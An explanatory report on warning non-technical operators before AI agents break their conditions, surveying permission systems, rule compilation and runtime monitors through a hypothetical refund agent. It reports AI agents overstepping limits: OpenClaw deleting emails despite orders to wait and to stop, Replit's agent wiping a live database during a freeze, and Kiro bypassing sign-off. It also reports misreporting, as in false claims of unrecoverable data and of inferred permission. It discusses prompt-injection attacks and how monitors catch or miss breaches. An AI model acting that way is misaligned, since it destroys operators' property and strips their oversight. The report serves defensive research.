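# Alerting non-technical operators before an AI agent breaks their conditions or goals

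## The agent, the operator and the conditions

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The tools turn its output into actions, such as sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a database record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent reasons "with some degree of autonomy" and works towards goals that its user specifies. The operator (many papers say "user") is the person who puts the agent to work, sets its conditions and answers for the result.

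Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators and machines with fixed functions. An AI agent's operator may have no training, and assigns open-ended work in ordinary language. Such an operator needs a warning, in terms they can act on, before the agent does something they ruled out. They also need a way to respond that changes what the agent does next. Two well-documented cases show what happens without such a warning.

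### Two agents that went past their instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that people connect to their own accounts. Its website advertises that it can clear the inbox, send emails and check its owner in for flights, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts, quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, wrote "Do not do that", told it to stop, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". None of these messages, sent from her phone, stopped it, so she ran to the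 computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes by hand.

Yue blames compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which holds the operator's messages and everything the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to the lossy compression of a JPEG image. Yue's workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was far bigger, and she thinks her instruction was lost during compaction.

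This is Yue's own diagnosis, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and she wondered whether she had missed one. When she confronted the agent, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That seems to contradict the explanation that the agent had lost her instruction, but it is weak evidence, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. In the same reply, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, well short of the "entire inbox" in some retellings.

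Messages from the agent filled Yue's screen. Most were raw commands, with an occasional readable comment about a "nuclear option" for old mail. They described the deletions but did not delay any of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is running. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" command. If they were right, the exact wording mattered, and Yue, a specialist in AI safety, did not find it under pressure.

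The second case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from ordinary descriptions. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software-subscription business. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning no changes to anything, and had issued eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's own count held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did recover it.

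The counts and the warnings come from Lemkin alone, but Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming the deletion and calling it "unacceptable". Fortune also calls Lemkin a software engineer, which looks like a mistake. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes him as a venture capital investor, and in SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding* he distinguishes himself from "real" developers. He was not a developer, but he knew the industry well because he had co-founded a large software company.

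Lemkin never suspected that the version he was testing shared a database with the live app. He also couldn't see that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, which made his order just more text for the agent to follow or not. In his SaaStr guide, he estimates that adding "NO CHANGES WITHOUT ASKING" to every prompt cut unwanted changes by roughly 80%, provided he did so consistently. That is one person's estimate, but it fits what happened, since repeating the instruction helped but did not protect the database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that the safety of the data no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

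Wang and colleagues generalise the point from 695 incidents, which they selected from two public repositories of AI failures. What a person can know, see, stop and undo, they argue, depends on how much the agent completes between one moment of human involvement and the next, and the people who deploy the agent fix that. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 turned up where a person took part at every step as well as where the agent worked alone, so mere presence is no guarantee. (The repositories collect publicly reported cases. They can show that a kind of failure happens, but hardly how often.)

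### Conditions, goals and breaches

A condition is a limit the operator sets on what the agent may do, such as a spending cap, a ban on sharing addresses, or Yue's order to wait. A goal is a result the operator wants over time, such as answering complaints within a day. An agent can break a condition with one action, so there is a definite moment just before that action when a warning would help. A goal is more often lost over a series of steps that each look fine, and nobody can point to the step that caused the loss. A breach is an action, or a course of actions, that violates a condition or puts a goal out of reach.

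Overreach is an action outside the task the agent received, whether or not a written condition forbids it. Wang and colleagues mention Amazon's Kiro agent, which was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Skipping the sign-off was a breach. Taking down the service would have been overreach even if Amazon had never written a rule about it. This matters especially for non-technical operators, who cannot list in advance everything an agent might do.

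When a breach may be coming, there are four possible responses:

- proceed: the agent carries on and the operator hears nothing;
- send a notice: the operator gets a message while the agent carries on;
- ask: a request for input pauses the agent until the operator decides, or until a deadline passes;
- stop: the system blocks the action without waiting for anyone.

An alert is any message telling the operator that a breach is coming or has begun, so it is either a notice or a request for input. The stream of commands on Yue's phone was at best a series of notices, but her instruction called for a request for input before the first deletion. Lemkin's freeze called for a stop. An agent should not ask before every action, because people who must approve many mostly harmless actions pay less attention to each (approval fatigue) and may have stopped reading the requests by the time a harmful one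 appears.

### What a non-technical operator can judge

A non-technical operator, such as a clinic manager, office worker or shop owner, knows the work the agent does but cannot read its code, logs or tool calls. Some evidence on how well such people do with agents comes from programming, where one would expect them to do worst. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcripts, inferred each person's occupation where it could (in about 70% of sessions) and judged whether the session achieved what the person wanted. Verified success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time and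 everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%.

Knowing the task made more difference than having a software job. The model rated each person from novice to expert on the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, 15% of novice sessions reached verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

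In this study, Anthropic examined its own product and could not observe what happened to the work afterwards. Occupation is a rough stand-in for the ability to read code, since many scientists and analysts can read it. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected the person, so a session that went badly may have lowered its user's rating. More importantly for this report, the study did not measure whether agents kept to conditions while completing a task, and it excluded agents that run without a person in the conversation. It supports the claim that people outside software can direct an agent well in a field they know, but it does not show that they would notice if the agent broke their conditions.

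There is some reason to think they would not. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). One prompt set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. An operator's conditions are part of the planning, but the agent breaks them during execution, which the operator has mostly handed over. Prompts from experts set off more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices, so the people best able to spot a problem also had more actions taking place between checks.

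Yan, whose work concerns people without professional software backgrounds, argues that the difficulty is understanding what an agent's actions mean. These people have to judge consequences (spending, publishing, deletion, access to private data), but the tools have technical names that don't describe those consequences. Memorising the names would not help for long, because the agent picks the tools, the operator does not see the calls, and the set of tools can change during a task. For example, a shop owner can decide in seconds whether to refund a customer $180 for a scratched table, but if she were shown the payment system call that would issue the refund, she would have to guess what it does.

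Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, argued that training non-technical operators beforehand is not enough. He proposed judging assistive systems partly by how wide a range of people can operate them, along with the range of tasks, the ease of changing the system's behaviour and the safety guarantees. Improving a system on one of these criteria can make it worse on another: a robot vacuum cleaner is safe enough with almost anyone because it does so little, while an industrial robot is safe because only skilled people may change what it does. But under a standard that requires only that qualified operators can use a system safely, the maker of an unsafe system can always say that the operator lacked training. So he added a second principle, that a system must make it easy for its operators to *learn* to use it safely, which makes training part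 of the system's function. Srivastava offered principles rather than measurements. Still, Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake", which shows how readily people blame the operator, even when the operator is an expert.

### The refund agent

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customer messages and issue refunds through the shop's payment system. She has given it three conditions in plain words: "ask me before any refund over $200", "keep refunds under $1,500 a month" and "never share a customer's address". Her goal is for every complaint to get an answer within a day. She knows her stock, margins and regular customers, but she has never opened the agent's logs.

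Suppose that on the 24th of the month the agent has paid out $1,340 in refunds, and a customer asks for $180 back on a scratched table. The refund is below $200, so the first condition allows it, but it would bring the month's total to $1,520 and break the second. The agent should alert the owner after it decides on the refund and before it sends the money. A request for input seems right, because she may well prefer going over her cap to losing the customer. If a caller claiming to be a delivery driver asks for a buyer's address, the agent should stop without asking her, because she said never to give one out. The goal needs to be monitored differently. If nine complaints are waiting at four in the afternoon and the oldest came in twenty hours ago, no condition is at risk, but a notice now would give her time to answer a few herself.

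A monitor is a program or model, separate from the agent, that checks the agent's actions against the conditions to spot these moments. Three measures describe how well it works. Recall is the share of real breaches that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real breaches.

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, but the difference matters a lot to the owner. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a month, 10 of which would be breaches, and the monitor flags 8 of those 10 along with 24 of the 490 harmless actions. Recall is 80% and the false alarm rate is just under 5%. Precision is only 25%, because 8 of the owner's 32 alerts were about a real breach and the other 24 interrupted her work for nothing. Breaches are rare, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alerts than true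 ones.

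## Turning the operator's wishes into rules that can be checked

A monitor can check an action against a condition only if the condition is written as a test with a definite answer. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car agent that must close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. A language model translates this policy into an action that triggers the rule (switching on the air conditioning), a tool that fetches the facts (each window's position), a comparison (more than 20% open) and a remedy (closing that window). A program can then apply the rule without interpreting any language. If a sentence contains several requirements, the model first splits it into rules with one condition and one remedy each.

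The furniture shop owner's "ask me before any refund over $200" has the same parts. The trigger is the payment system's refund tool, the fact is the amount, the comparison is "more than 200", and the remedy is a request for input. Together they form a standing rule, which settles in advance whether actions of a certain kind are allowed, forbidden or sent to the operator. The owner's request is easy to turn into a rule because it concerns a single action and contains a number, but many of the things operators want are harder to translate.

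### The information each kind of condition needs

The simplest conditions depend on the details of one action, so checking them requires only the name of the tool and the values the agent passes to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from rules for such checks. The rules can compare amounts, check whether a recipient is on a list and match patterns in text, but each rule covers only the current action.

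Checking each refund on its own can't enforce a limit such as "$1,500 a month", because the check also needs to know how much the agent has already paid out that month. The system therefore has to store a running total that carries over from one task to the next. Suppose the total is $1,340 and the agent starts two $100 refunds at once. Each check calculates a new total of $1,440 and allows its refund, so the month ends at $1,540. To prevent this, the system has to add each refund to the total on approval, before checking the next one, instead of waiting for the payment to clear.

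Other conditions concern the order of steps, such as "verify the caller's identity before opening a record". Checking these requires the trace, the ordered record of what the agent has done so far in a task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that handles such rules. In one example, it blocks a protected action if the trace contains no approval for it. FORGE also tracks which earlier messages and results may have influenced an action. An email is harmless if its text draws only on a public document, but it may be a leak if the agent has also read a confidential file. Checking the tool's name can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent uses the same email tool in both.

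A person or a model has to judge whether a message meets the condition "be polite", and two readers may disagree. It helps to replace part of the condition with things a program can observe. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite vague rules until every term is observable and has a yes-or-no value. For the shop, "polite" might become "uses the customer's name, apologises for delays, contains no insults". A message could pass all of these tests and still be rude, so a model would have to judge the rest, and its judgement is a better reason to notify the operator than to block the message.

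A goal needs a measure and a forecast. For "answer every complaint within a day", the measure is the age of the oldest unanswered complaint, and the forecast is whether the agent will get through the queue in time. A check that waits for the 24-hour mark can only report that the goal is already lost. (The next section explains how monitors check sequences and make forecasts.)

### Converting the refund agent's conditions

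The table converts the owner's three conditions and her goal. All the figures are illustrative.

| The owner's words | The test | If the test is met | What her words leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ask me before any refund over $200" | This refund is more than $200 | Ask | Do two $150 refunds on one order count as $300? Does store credit count? |
| "keep refunds under $1,500 a month" | Refunds so far this month plus this one reach $1,500 | Ask | A calendar month or the last 30 days? Do refunds she issues herself count? |
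| "never share a customer's address" | An outgoing message contains a customer's address | Stop | May the courier have it? May the customer? Is a postcode an address? |
| every complaint answered within a day | The oldest complaint's age plus its expected wait exceeds 24 hours | Send a notice | Does "we have received your message" count as an answer? Do Sundays count? |

The question about two $150 refunds can come up without any trickery, for example if a customer reports a scratched leg on Monday and a missing drawer handle on Thursday. If the owner says the two refunds count as $300, her condition applies to the total refunded on each order, so the check now also needs a record of past refunds.

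Her ban on sharing addresses has the opposite problem. A literal test would be too strict, because the shop delivers furniture and the courier needs the address. She probably means that the agent should not give an address to anyone who writes or calls, but may send it to the courier's booking system. A model could infer this, but only she can confirm that it is what she meant.

If the rule is attached only to the refund tool, the agent can still compensate a customer with store credit, such as a $300 discount code, through a different tool. The owner cares about the money spent, regardless of which tool the agent uses.

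### Why a rule in the prompt is a request

The owner could instead paste her conditions into the agent's prompt, the written instructions it works from. Palumbo and colleagues describe this kind of defence as easy to add, but with no guarantee that the agent will comply. Like Yue's order to wait and Lemkin's code freeze, the conditions would be requests in the agent's context window that nothing forces it to follow. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent can make a different decision when an instruction is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same, and that an email it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection).

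Software outside the model enforces the rules by checking each tool call before it runs and blocking any that is forbidden. The block works whether the agent forgot the condition, misread it or was tricked. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to divert an agent from banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent still completed its proper tasks about as often. The test covered attacks, and a shop owner has at least as much to fear from honest mistakes, but the block should work against both because it depends only on the call.

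This protection covers only the actions that pass through the checking software. Progent does not control what an agent writes in its answers, and when it runs as a separate proxy, it misses any tools built into the agent. FORGE's guarantees hold only if every sensitive action goes through its monitor and the monitor's facts are correct. If the owner records some refunds only in a notebook, the monthly total will be too low, and the check will let through refunds that it should have sent to her.

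Putting the conditions in the prompt still helps, because the agent can then plan around them. The wording of a refusal can also affect what the agent does next. When Progent blocks a call, its default message includes the reason and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments". That is sensible advice for an agent misled by a planted instruction, but an agent blocked from refunding $300 might respond by issuing two refunds of $150.

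### What existing permission systems offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. It divides the work into three stages: the person specifies what they want, the system turns that into internal rules, and something enforces the rules. The table lists the options at each stage, from least to most user control.

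| Stage | Options |
|---|---|
| Specify | no way to state a rule; natural language; labels such as "private" and "public"; a menu; structured rules; any program the user cares to write |
| Derive | no user input; a model predicts the rules from the request and its context; a model compiles the user's stated rules; a fixed procedure translates them; the system uses them exactly as written |
| Enforce | nothing beyond the agent's own best effort; checks supplied by the makers of the tools; a model judges compliance; a model writes checking code for each task; a model writes the code once, in advance; ordinary software checks; the user decides each time |

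Six of the proposals accept rules in natural language, and another five predict the rules instead of asking the user for them. Twelve enforce rules without relying on a model's judgment. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. However, their lists place FORGE in all three categories, so the combination may be closer to being achieved than they suggest. Only six proposals clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and this gap matters more to a shop owner.

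Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. All offered permission menus except ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permission settings for its remote browser. None let the user set an enforced $200 threshold. The products tended either to ask for approval repeatedly or to leave the decision to a model whose reasoning the user could neither see nor control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to grant it in advance. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default and, once switched on, applied to every tool in the session.

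Claude's menu offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as needing no approval. When asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked. These products are closed and change often, so the findings describe how they behaved in mid-2026.

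### Rules written by hand, chosen from a menu or compiled by a model

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The transfer to the son goes through without delay, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would wait for confirmation.

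Rules like this are precise, and checking one takes a few milliseconds. With rules written by the researchers, an agent controlling a robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But someone has to write the code that decides who counts as family. A non-technical operator cannot do that, and programmers make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand remains error-prone even with Progent's tools for finding faulty or overlapping ones.

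A menu needs no code, but its choices are coarse. If the shop owner can only allow all refunds, block them all or require her approval for each one, she can't let $5 refunds go out automatically and still review a $900 one.

Compiling rules from natural language could give operators the precision of code without requiring them to program. ShieldAgent uses a language model (GPT-4o) to extract each policy from policy documents, along with its definitions and scope, and translate it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Further passes correct the translation, split compound rules and merge duplicates. To find the vaguest rules, the system measures how closely each term resembles its nearest neighbours, assuming that specific terms resemble theirs less, and rates each rule by its vaguest term. Experts may then review the result.

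Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of violated rules with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. In the refund example, a false alarm rate of about that size made three out of four alerts false. The reported figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how many rules the model translated correctly. ShieldAgent also gives its rules learned weights and combines them into a probability that an action is safe. This makes it less sensitive to a badly extracted rule, but it suits a long policy handbook better than an owner who has said the agent must never do something.

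Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the translation more directly by having OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. Newer models have long since surpassed o1. For programming and robot tasks, the researchers gave o1 a tenth of the dangerous scenarios as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For driving, where o1 had no example scenarios, its rules prevented violations in five of eight cases.

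The robot result is harder to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the share of risky cases the rules stopped. It says they stopped 95.56%, a figure it also calls their precision, but it reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall is the share of risky cases stopped. If 95.56% is the precision, the rules missed nearly three in ten risky cases.

The individual mistakes are more useful than the totals, because an operator's wording could lead a newer model to make the same ones. Given "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. When a rule came with examples of sensitive files, o1 tended to protect only those files. A rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine. In the shop, "don't be too generous with refunds" could become a ban on refunds, and "never share an address, for example by email" could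 become a check on email alone. Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend stating requirements more precisely, but non-technical operators will often need help to see where their wording is vague.

Progent also uses a model, but limits the effect of its mistakes. The model drafts rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change only narrows the rules, meaning that the new rules allow no tool call that the old ones blocked. Narrowings take effect automatically, and all other changes need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval. When a person reviewed the first draft and every change that needed approval, no attack succeeded, though this doesn't show that a shop owner would review them equally well.

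A model drafts the rules from the operator's words, ordinary software enforces them wherever a yes-or-no test exists, and no rule is loosened without the operator's agreement. This looks like the best available option for a non-technical operator, though the model's draft is its weak point.

### Sorting tools by their consequences

The discount code showed why a rule about money should not be tied to a single tool. In Yan's system, the operator writes rules about consequences, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. A language model uses each tool's name, description and list of inputs to label what the tool can do, so one rule on spending covers every tool that can spend money.

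To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools and chose 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and largely agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and kept 100 for the test. The model's set of action labels matched the human set exactly for 69.0% of those 100. It got the main action right for 90.0%, so many of the mismatches involved a secondary action, such as sending, for a tool that mainly creates something but can also send it. Simpler methods did worse. For example, keyword matching agreed exactly with the human labels for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

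Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending the model's low-confidence labels to the operator reduced the misses to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted to 7%. This helped only a little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan had it label ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels between runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

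Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The test set was harder than a typical collection of tools, so a shop might see fewer errors. But a wrong label causes the same error every time the agent uses that tool. If the model fails to mark the discount-code tool as spending, the spending rule will not apply to any discount code. A shop's agent may have only a dozen or so tools, so whoever installs it could check all their labels in an afternoon. The owner should not be the one to check them, because she has no reason to understand the tools' technical names.

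The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call does. A label can mark the refund tool as one that spends money, but applying the $200 threshold still requires checking the amount of each refund.

### Confirming the rules with the operator

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees assume that the rules faithfully represent what the user wants. Several systems therefore have a person review the draft rules before they are used. *QuadSentinel* (2025), which compiles a policy book into true-or-false statements and rules, includes an optional expert review, as ShieldAgent does. The shop owner cannot read compiled rules but can judge specific cases, so the following procedure adapts the research to her. No study cited here has tested the whole procedure with people like her.

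1. **Write each rule back in plain words.** *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) explains why checks on a rule's form aren't enough: a rule that names the wrong resource passes them as long as that resource exists. Its system has a model write each compiled rule in plain language, and a separate model call compares the result with the original sentence and the two sentences before it. A person settles every mismatch before the rules take effect. If the owner's cap had come out as "keep each refund under $1,500", she would notice at once.

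2. **Replay the rules as concrete cases.** The shop's past refunds are ideal for this. The owner might learn that, of last month's 30 refunds, 25 would have gone through, 4 would have come to her and 1 would have been blocked (illustrative figures), and she could look at the 5. Yan recommends showing people typical actions that a rule would send back to them, and how often it would do so, before they choose it. This matters because most of the rules that people wrote in Yan's experiment with 113 participants were "ask" rules, which leave the decision for later.

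3. **Ask about borderline cases.** The best questions are those where two reasonable readings of a condition give different results. A solver like Progent's could help to find them. Given one version of the $200 rule that counts each refund separately and another that adds up refunds on the same order, it could look for a case that one allows and the other doesn't, such as a second $150 refund on an order. The owner then answers a question about a customer and never sees the rules. A few such questions per condition should be enough, starting with the cases that would cost most if the system guessed wrong.

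4. **Settle conflicts.** The usual method is to let the strictest rule win. In Progent and FORGE a ban overrides a permission, and in Yan's system the most restrictive matching rule applies. This settles the case of the $180 refund on the 24th: one rule allows it, the other asks, so the agent asks. If several people set rules, Progent can rank them, so that a weekend assistant could tighten the owner's rules but not loosen them. Strictness cannot settle a conflict between a condition and a goal. If a customer wants $400 back on Saturday morning and the owner doesn't look at her phone until Monday, the agent can't both wait for her and resolve the complaint within a day. She has to say which matters more, or decide that a holding reply counts as an answer.

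5. **Choose a default for whatever no rule covers.** Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, Yan's system asks the operator, and FORGE leaves the choice to whoever sets it up. A block on everything would make the shop's agent useless until someone had listed every harmless action, and asking about everything would bury the owner in requests. A workable default would let the agent look up stock and opening hours freely, and ask before any other action that spends, sends, deletes or reads private data. She should choose this default as carefully as her conditions, because it will often be all that stands in the way of overreach she did not think to forbid.

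## Detecting a breach before it happens

A monitor that has the operator's confirmed rules must still apply them early enough for someone to act. Lead time is the time, or number of steps, between an alert and the breach it warns of. It ranges from an instant, when the monitor inspects an action the agent is about to take, to several days, when a total is slowly approaching a limit. Earlier warnings tend to be less accurate because the monitor has to estimate more of what the agent will do.

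A warning an instant before the action can be enough if the software holds the action while it waits for an answer. The furniture shop's owner may take an hour to reply, but the refund does not go out in the meantime. Without a hold, she needs enough time to read and understand the message and reach the agent before it acts.

The table applies each method to the $180 refund that would break the shop's monthly cap on the 24th. The dates are illustrative.

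| Method | What it uses | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the proposed action | The refund call alone | None, because $180 is below the $200 limit |
| Check over the trace | The call and the month's running total | The 24th, just before the money goes out |
| Model as judge | The owner's conditions in plain words and a record of the agent's work | The 24th, if the record includes the total and the model adds correctly |
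| Prediction of the agent's next steps | The current situation and the agent's likely behaviour | The 24th, a few steps before the agent proposes the refund |
| Forecast from the total | Refunds so far this month and in past months | Around the 15th |
| The agent's own question | Whatever is in the agent's context window | Any time, or never |

### Checking the proposed action

The simplest monitor sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, such as a $240 refund on a particular order, the monitor holds it and checks the tool and values against the rules. It then runs the call, refuses it or sends it to the operator. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blocked call has no effects to undo.

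This check misses more breaches when a single call isn't enough to reveal them. One call is usually enough in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, where Li and colleagues found that AgentSpec caught 96.7% of violations and Progent 95.0%. They also tested both systems on 152 recorded runs in which agents used "skills", packages of instructions and tools whose documentation sets rules, such as validating a file before passing it on. Many of these rules concern several actions together, and the share of violations caught fell to 47.2% for AgentSpec and 55.6% for Progent.

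Progent also flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs. Its rules listed the permitted calls, but the documentation rarely names every safe command, so Progent rejected harmless calls missing from the list. Li and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system, so their choice of runs may have favoured it. AgentSpec did better in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested it in simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. It raised the rule-following score of agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from 37.79% without a safeguard to 82.27%.

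### Checking the trace

In one of the retail tests, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity first, but the agent skipped this step, opened the order and disclosed its details. Opening an order is a routine call, so the breach was visible only in the trace, where the identity check was missing.

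Temporal logic, the notation that ShieldAgent uses, can express such rules. It adds operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier point", to ordinary statements that are true or false. For the furniture shop, the rule would be:

□(open(x) → ◇⁻ confirm(x))

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with a minus sign means "at some earlier point". In words, whenever the agent opens an order belonging to customer x, it must already have confirmed the identity of x. Suppose a Mrs Hill writes to the shop:

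1. The agent reads her message. It is not opening an order, so the rule requires nothing.
2. The agent confirms Mrs Hill's identity by email. The monitor adds this to the trace.
3. The agent proposes to open Mrs Hill's order. The monitor finds the confirmation from step 2 and allows the call.
4. Mrs Hill asks about her neighbour Mr Osei's sofa, and the agent proposes to open his order. The trace contains no confirmation for Mr Osei, so the monitor blocks the call.

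Steps 3 and 4 use the same tool, and both come after a confirmation. Only the x, which ties the order to the person confirmed, distinguishes the harmless call from the breach. To measure how much such details matter, Li and colleagues hid the values inside each call from their monitor, and its recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

#### Applying a rule while the agent writes its call

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that applies these rules while the model is still writing a tool call. It reads the partial call, looks up any facts it needs in the company's records, and uses a solver to decide whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model write something else. With open-weight models, it can go back and change a single value. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities needed for this, so with their models Agent-C requests a new call.

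With Agent-C, the score for following the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The rule-following scores reached 100% because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks a rule, so they do not show that the rules match what the operator meant.

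For example, one retail rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. In a test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its prompt contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human. But the formal rule, as printed, accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, so it would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool makes its own check.

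#### Rules about what must happen later

Some rules require a later action, such as "if the agent promises a refund, it must eventually issue it". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes TRAC, a monitor that rewrites a rule after every step to show what remains to be done. When the agent promises Mrs Hill a refund, TRAC adds "eventually issue Mrs Hill's refund" to the rule, then removes it once the agent issues the refund. After each step, TRAC reports the rule as satisfied, violated or still undecided.

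If an agent promises a refund without a deadline, a monitor may never be able to determine whether the promise was broken, because the agent could still issue the refund later. VIGIL, the monitor built by Li and colleagues, judges such obligations at the end of the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a similar system, does the same. But a shop's agent may work all year without a clear end, so its obligations need deadlines.

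*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns deadlines into countdowns. One of its driving rules gives a car ten seconds to start moving after a light turns green, if the way is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when the light changes, cancels it when the car moves, and reports a violation if time runs out. For the shop, each complaint would start a 24-hour countdown and an answer would cancel it. The monitor could warn the owner when four hours remained.

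TRAC's basic version treats a broken rule as permanently broken. If a rule applies repeatedly, such as a deadline for each answer, the first late answer would hide every later one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore added a version that resets the rule after each violation.

Temporal operators describe the order of events but do not add up money, so the $1,500 cap still needs its running total. AgentLTL keeps similar running records of quantities such as the number of tool calls, and its rules can refer to them.

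#### Blocking, warning and stopping

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Every model had the most trouble with the overall order of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. An operator who looked only at the answers would have missed most of these violations.

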